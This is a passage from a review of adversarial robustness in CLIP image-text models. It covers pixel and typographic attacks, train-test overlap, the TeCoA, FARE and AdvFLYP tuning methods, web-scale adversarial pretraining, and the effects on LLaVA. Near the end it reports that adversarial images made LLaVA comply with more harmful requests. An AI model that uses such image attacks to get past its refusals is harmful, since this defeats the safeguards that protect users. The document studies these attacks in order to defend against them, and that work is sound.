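All the CLIP models have positive effective robustness on natural shifts, which fits Taori and colleagues' finding that only larger training sets helped with several such shifts. Wang, Jia and colleagues report that CLIP is more accurate than its ImageNet-trained counterpart on every natural shift except ImageNetV2. That is true of the ResNets, but the transformers gain clearly only on renditions and sketches. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 is an unusually strong baseline. Its accuracy of 84.2% is close to Liu and colleagues' figure for a ViT-B pretrained on the wider ImageNet collection, so it was probably trained on extra data too.

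CLIP scored an average of 11.8 points lower than the ImageNet networks on synthetic shifts and attacks. Much of this gap may come from its lower clean accuracy on ImageNet, since its effective robustness on these tests was comparable.

Ten of the attacks make small pixel changes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. When the attacker can compute gradients over many steps, the CLIP and ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s both score about zero, but the median successful change was about half as large for CLIP. CLIP also did worse under an attack that uses only the model's outputs, scoring 30.5% (roughly 51% of its clean accuracy) compared with 57.9% (roughly 76%) for the ImageNet network. CLIP did better against images designed to fool a different network, but that network was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, which probably has more in common with the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

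The eleventh attack writes the name of a wrong class on the picture in several places, a plainly visible change that exceeds the usual limits on perturbation size. Accuracy dropped to 22.6% for CLIP's ResNet-50, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 kept 68.7%. Training on captions makes CLIP respond to written words as well as objects, a weakness that ordinary classifiers hardly have.

### How much of the natural robustness is overlap?

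CLIP may do well on some natural distribution shifts because it has already seen the test images, or very similar ones. Wang, Jia and colleagues tested this by comparing embeddings of training and test images and deleting every test image that was too similar to a training image. Because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, the researchers used YFCC100M, which they describe as a subset of it. After the deletions, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have artificially altered textures. The researchers conclude that overlap between training and test images explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

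This is suggestive, but ImageNetV2 is the shift where CLIP had no advantage. The deleted images may also have been the easiest, because a picture that resembles many web photographs is probably a typical example of its class. Testing an ImageNet-trained network on the same reduced set would help. If its accuracy fell as much as CLIP's, overlap with CLIP's training data would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

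CLIP can also benefit without having seen any test images, because its web training data include many drawings, as do the Instagram pictures in Taori and colleagues' study.

### Adversarial tuning on ImageNet

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the standard way to make CLIP robust, known as TeCoA. It trains the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures and keeps the text embeddings of the thousand class names fixed. With $f_k(z)=\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))$ for the score of class $k$, it minimises

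$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

averaged over the training images $x$ with labels $y$. This is adversarial training with a last layer made of text. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, explains the choice by noting that standard adversarial training breaks the match between images and text that zero-shot classification depends on.

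Mao and colleagues report that robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They tested against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) retested the published model, a ViT-B/32, on 13 datasets not used in tuning. Average robust accuracy at 1/255 was 38.2%, up from 0.3% for the original CLIP, while clean accuracy was 50.3%, down from 64.1%. The training was then repeated with fewer passes through the data and ten attack steps instead of two. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, but the average on the other datasets stayed at 38.2%. In *OODRobustBench*, networks with higher robust accuracy on the original data usually had higher robust accuracy after a shift too. Those networks were tested on new images of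 familiar classes, while most of the classes in the 13 datasets were also new.

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a different loss, FARE, which uses neither labels nor text. With $\phi_0$ for the original image encoder, it is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Fine-tuning trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. Two passes through ImageNet are enough, and they take about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training.

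The next table compares the two losses on ViT-L/14, a larger encoder, with tuning budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attacks are the first two of the four in AutoAttack, run on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, tuned at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
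| FARE, tuned at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, tuned at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, tuned at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's advantage on the other datasets is mainly in clean accuracy, which is about seven points higher at either tuning budget. Its half-point lead under the stronger attack comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. The FARE model scores 50% on PCAM with or without an attack, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the two models' averages under the stronger attack are 31.0% and 30.9%.

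On average, attacks remove nearly the same share of clean accuracy on the untuned datasets as on ImageNet. The TeCoA model tuned at 4/255 keeps 59% of its clean accuracy under the stronger attack on ImageNet, and the same share of its average clean accuracy on the other 13 datasets. Its lower robust accuracy on those datasets therefore reflects lower clean accuracy, as it mostly did on PACS.

The average overstates how well robustness carries over, though, because it includes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which share ImageNet's classes, and STL-10, which has only ten everyday classes. Under attack, the FARE model keeps 78% of its clean accuracy on STL-10 and 76% on Caltech101, but 22% on flower species, 20% on car models and 12% on aircraft. This fits Salman and colleagues' finding that only pretraining with small perturbations suited datasets such as aircraft and flowers.

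### Why the robustness spreads, and why clean accuracy falls

All the datasets share one image encoder, and the labels enter only through the text encoder, which the tuning leaves alone. If an attack barely moves the image embedding, it barely changes the score of any label, including labels that never appeared in tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a version of this. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\Big(\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2.$$

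The proof takes two steps.

1. A cosine is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two cosines differ by at most the distance between the two scaled image embeddings.
2. By the triangle inequality, scaling both embeddings to length 1 leaves them at most $2/\|\phi_0(x)\|_2$ times as far apart as before. The same holds with $\|\phi(x)\|_2$, so the smaller factor applies.

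The argument works for any two image embeddings, so $\phi(z)$ for an attacked image can replace $\phi(x)$. If, for example, the original embedding has length 20 and the tuned encoder's embedding of the attacked image is 1 away from it, no label's score can differ by more than 0.1 from the score the original encoder gives it on the clean image. The top label therefore stays the same if it originally led every other label by more than 0.2. Like the condition of Nern and colleagues for a new last layer, this guarantee helps only if the embedding is stable on the new images, and FARE enforces stability only on ImageNet images.

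TeCoA has no term that keeps embeddings close to the originals. Training requires only that each ImageNet image match the correct one of a thousand fixed labels, so it can distort the embedding in any way that achieves this. Because TeCoA uses cosines, it also doesn't constrain the embedding's length. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet validation images.

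| Model | Clean image | Attacked image, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, tuned at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, tuned at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

With TeCoA, most of the displacement of image embeddings is present before any attack. The text embeddings of other datasets' labels do not move with them, so clean accuracy on those datasets falls. On ImageNet, the model tuned at 2/255 is more accurate than the original because it has had supervised training on that dataset.

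FARE reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures in ten classes, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3% after tuning at 4/255. ImageNet has few such pictures, and preserving the embeddings of ImageNet photographs evidently doesn't preserve those of satellite pictures.

### Other ways to preserve what CLIP has learned

Later methods mostly try to keep the tuned model closer to the original. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that tuning CLIP directly on attacked images may overfit, and adds a loss term that keeps its predictions close to the original model's. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) gives such a term more weight on difficult images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness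 of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the constraint to each image, using the original text encoder's responses to decide how the image's embedding may move.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, changed the data instead. They argue that a labelled dataset is a poor choice for tuning because every picture of a dog has to match the same short sentence, whereas CLIP learned from varied captions. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned images from the web, about as many as ImageNet has, and CLIP's own loss. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between attacked image $i$ and caption $j$, and a temperature $\tau$ that controls how sharply the loss separates them, the loss for a batch of $N$ pairs is

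$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand term rewards matching each image to its caption, and the right-hand term rewards matching each caption to its image. The attacker alters all the images in the batch together to make the matching fail.

Xing, Wang and colleagues report that this approach outperforms earlier tuning methods on 14 datasets, and that results improve steadily with more web data. Because web captions are noisy, the team also penalises changes in the embeddings and in the predictions. The first penalty helps clean accuracy, and the second helps robust accuracy.

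Rankings of these methods depend a good deal on the training set-up. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that one competing method was originally tuned on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels) and did worse when the same set-up was used on ImageNet. Its comparisons use Schlarmann and colleagues' improved settings for TeCoA, because the original ones would make TeCoA look weaker than it is.

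### Adversarial pretraining at web scale

Much larger gains come from training against attacks from the start. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model called ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B, about a billion captioned web images. They trained the text encoder on clean data, froze it, then trained the image encoder on attacked images in three stages, with larger images and more PGD steps at each stage. The attack budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training used almost six billion images, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

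Table cells with two figures give clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at 4/255. TeCoA and FARE are the versions tuned at 4/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9%, 42.5% | 70.8%, 35.4% | 74.8%, 60.0% |
| Caltech101 | 83.3% | 78.4%, 61.0% | 84.7%, 64.0% | 85.1%, 80.4% |
| Cars | 77.9% | 37.8%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 12.7% | 91.7%, 88.0% |
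| Aircraft | 31.6% | 11.8%, 2.0% | 22.0%, 2.4% | 40.3%, 30.4% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 38.4%, 12.4% | 58.0%, 12.2% | 77.0%, 66.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 48.8%, 18.0% | 55.2%, 16.3% | 78.1%, 43.8% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 22.5%, 6.5% | 18.2%, 11.1% | 37.8%, 5.0% |
| Average of nine datasets without ImageNet | 72.7% | 47.8%, 23.3% | 56.6%, 23.8% | 73.0%, 56.3% |

Scale seems to narrow the gap between ImageNet and other datasets. Robust accuracy on ImageNet exceeds the nine-dataset average by 19 points for TeCoA and 12 for FARE, but by only 4 for ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP's gap is smaller partly because it had no special training on ImageNet. But on the nine datasets, ΔCLIP also keeps 77% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 49% for TeCoA and 42% for FARE, and its clean accuracy matches the original CLIP's. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that tuning on ImageNet leads to overfitting because its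 pictures are not diverse enough.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder (ViT-H/14), takes larger images and ended its training at twice the attack budget. With FARE at 4/255, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, a larger encoder with smaller patches, raised Schlarmann and colleagues' average robust accuracy on other datasets from 21.9% to 32.4%. That gain is still much smaller than the one between FARE and ΔCLIP.

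Training on a billion web images did not make ΔCLIP robust on every kind of image. The clear failure is EuroSAT, where its clean accuracy is 25 points below the original CLIP's and its accuracy under attack is 5%, worse than random guessing.

ΔCLIP's results are also evidence about the ceilings that Li and colleagues proposed in *OODRobustBench*. ΔCLIP has 60% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and their fitted lines use that figure to predict its robust accuracy under each natural shift. The table compares ΔCLIP's results at the same perturbation budget with those predictions and with the predictions for a network that has 100% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

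| Test set | Line at 60% | Line at 100% | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 45% | 78% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 26% | 49% | 81.5% |
| ObjectNet | 12% | 24% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 1% | 2% | 21.6% |

On three of the four shifts, ΔCLIP exceeds the supposed ceiling by 19 to 32 points, more than small differences in the attacks and the choice of test images can explain. The ceilings therefore don't apply to adversarial training in general, and models trained on different data can exceed them.

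On ImageNetV2, the shifted dataset most like ImageNet, ΔCLIP is only about four points above the line. Its advantage is largest on renditions, perhaps mainly because it was trained against attacks on similar images from the web. An overlap test like CLIP's, but with attacked images, would help show how much of the robustness extends to unfamiliar images.

### From images to language

The robustness that an image encoder learns on ImageNet photographs can carry over to a different task as well as to different pictures. LLaVA passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which describes the picture or answers questions about it. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder with their tuned versions and left the rest of LLaVA unchanged. On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, the original LLaVA scored 74.5% on clean images and 0% under attack at 4/255. With the FARE encoder,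 it scored 68.3% and 30.5%, and with the TeCoA encoder, 63.2% and 31.7%.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether manipulated images could make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, an attack with a budget of 16/255 raised the number of successful requests from 12 to 24 out of 40. With the FARE encoder, 13 requests succeeded without an attack and 15 with one. They call this test preliminary because stronger attacks might succeed more often.

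Wang, Xie and colleagues trained the language model on attacked images too. With ΔCLIP as LLaVA's encoder, this raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 59.6% to 64.9% under attacks of size 4/255. On TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the images, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%. The same training failed completely when LLaVA used the ordinary CLIP encoder.

The attacks in these experiments all change images, whereas *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) studies small changes to text. It adversarially tunes CLIP's text encoder with a method called LEAF and tests it on zero-shot text classification datasets, including AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The tuning raised accuracy on altered text, so some robustness also carries over to new text datasets.

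The ViT-L/14 model had 74.4% clean accuracy on AG-News when images represented the topics. Both clean and robust accuracy were lower when only the text encoder was used. Sorting articles into a few topics is a much narrower task than writing free text, so these results are weak evidence about how adversarially trained chat models would behave on unfamiliar data.
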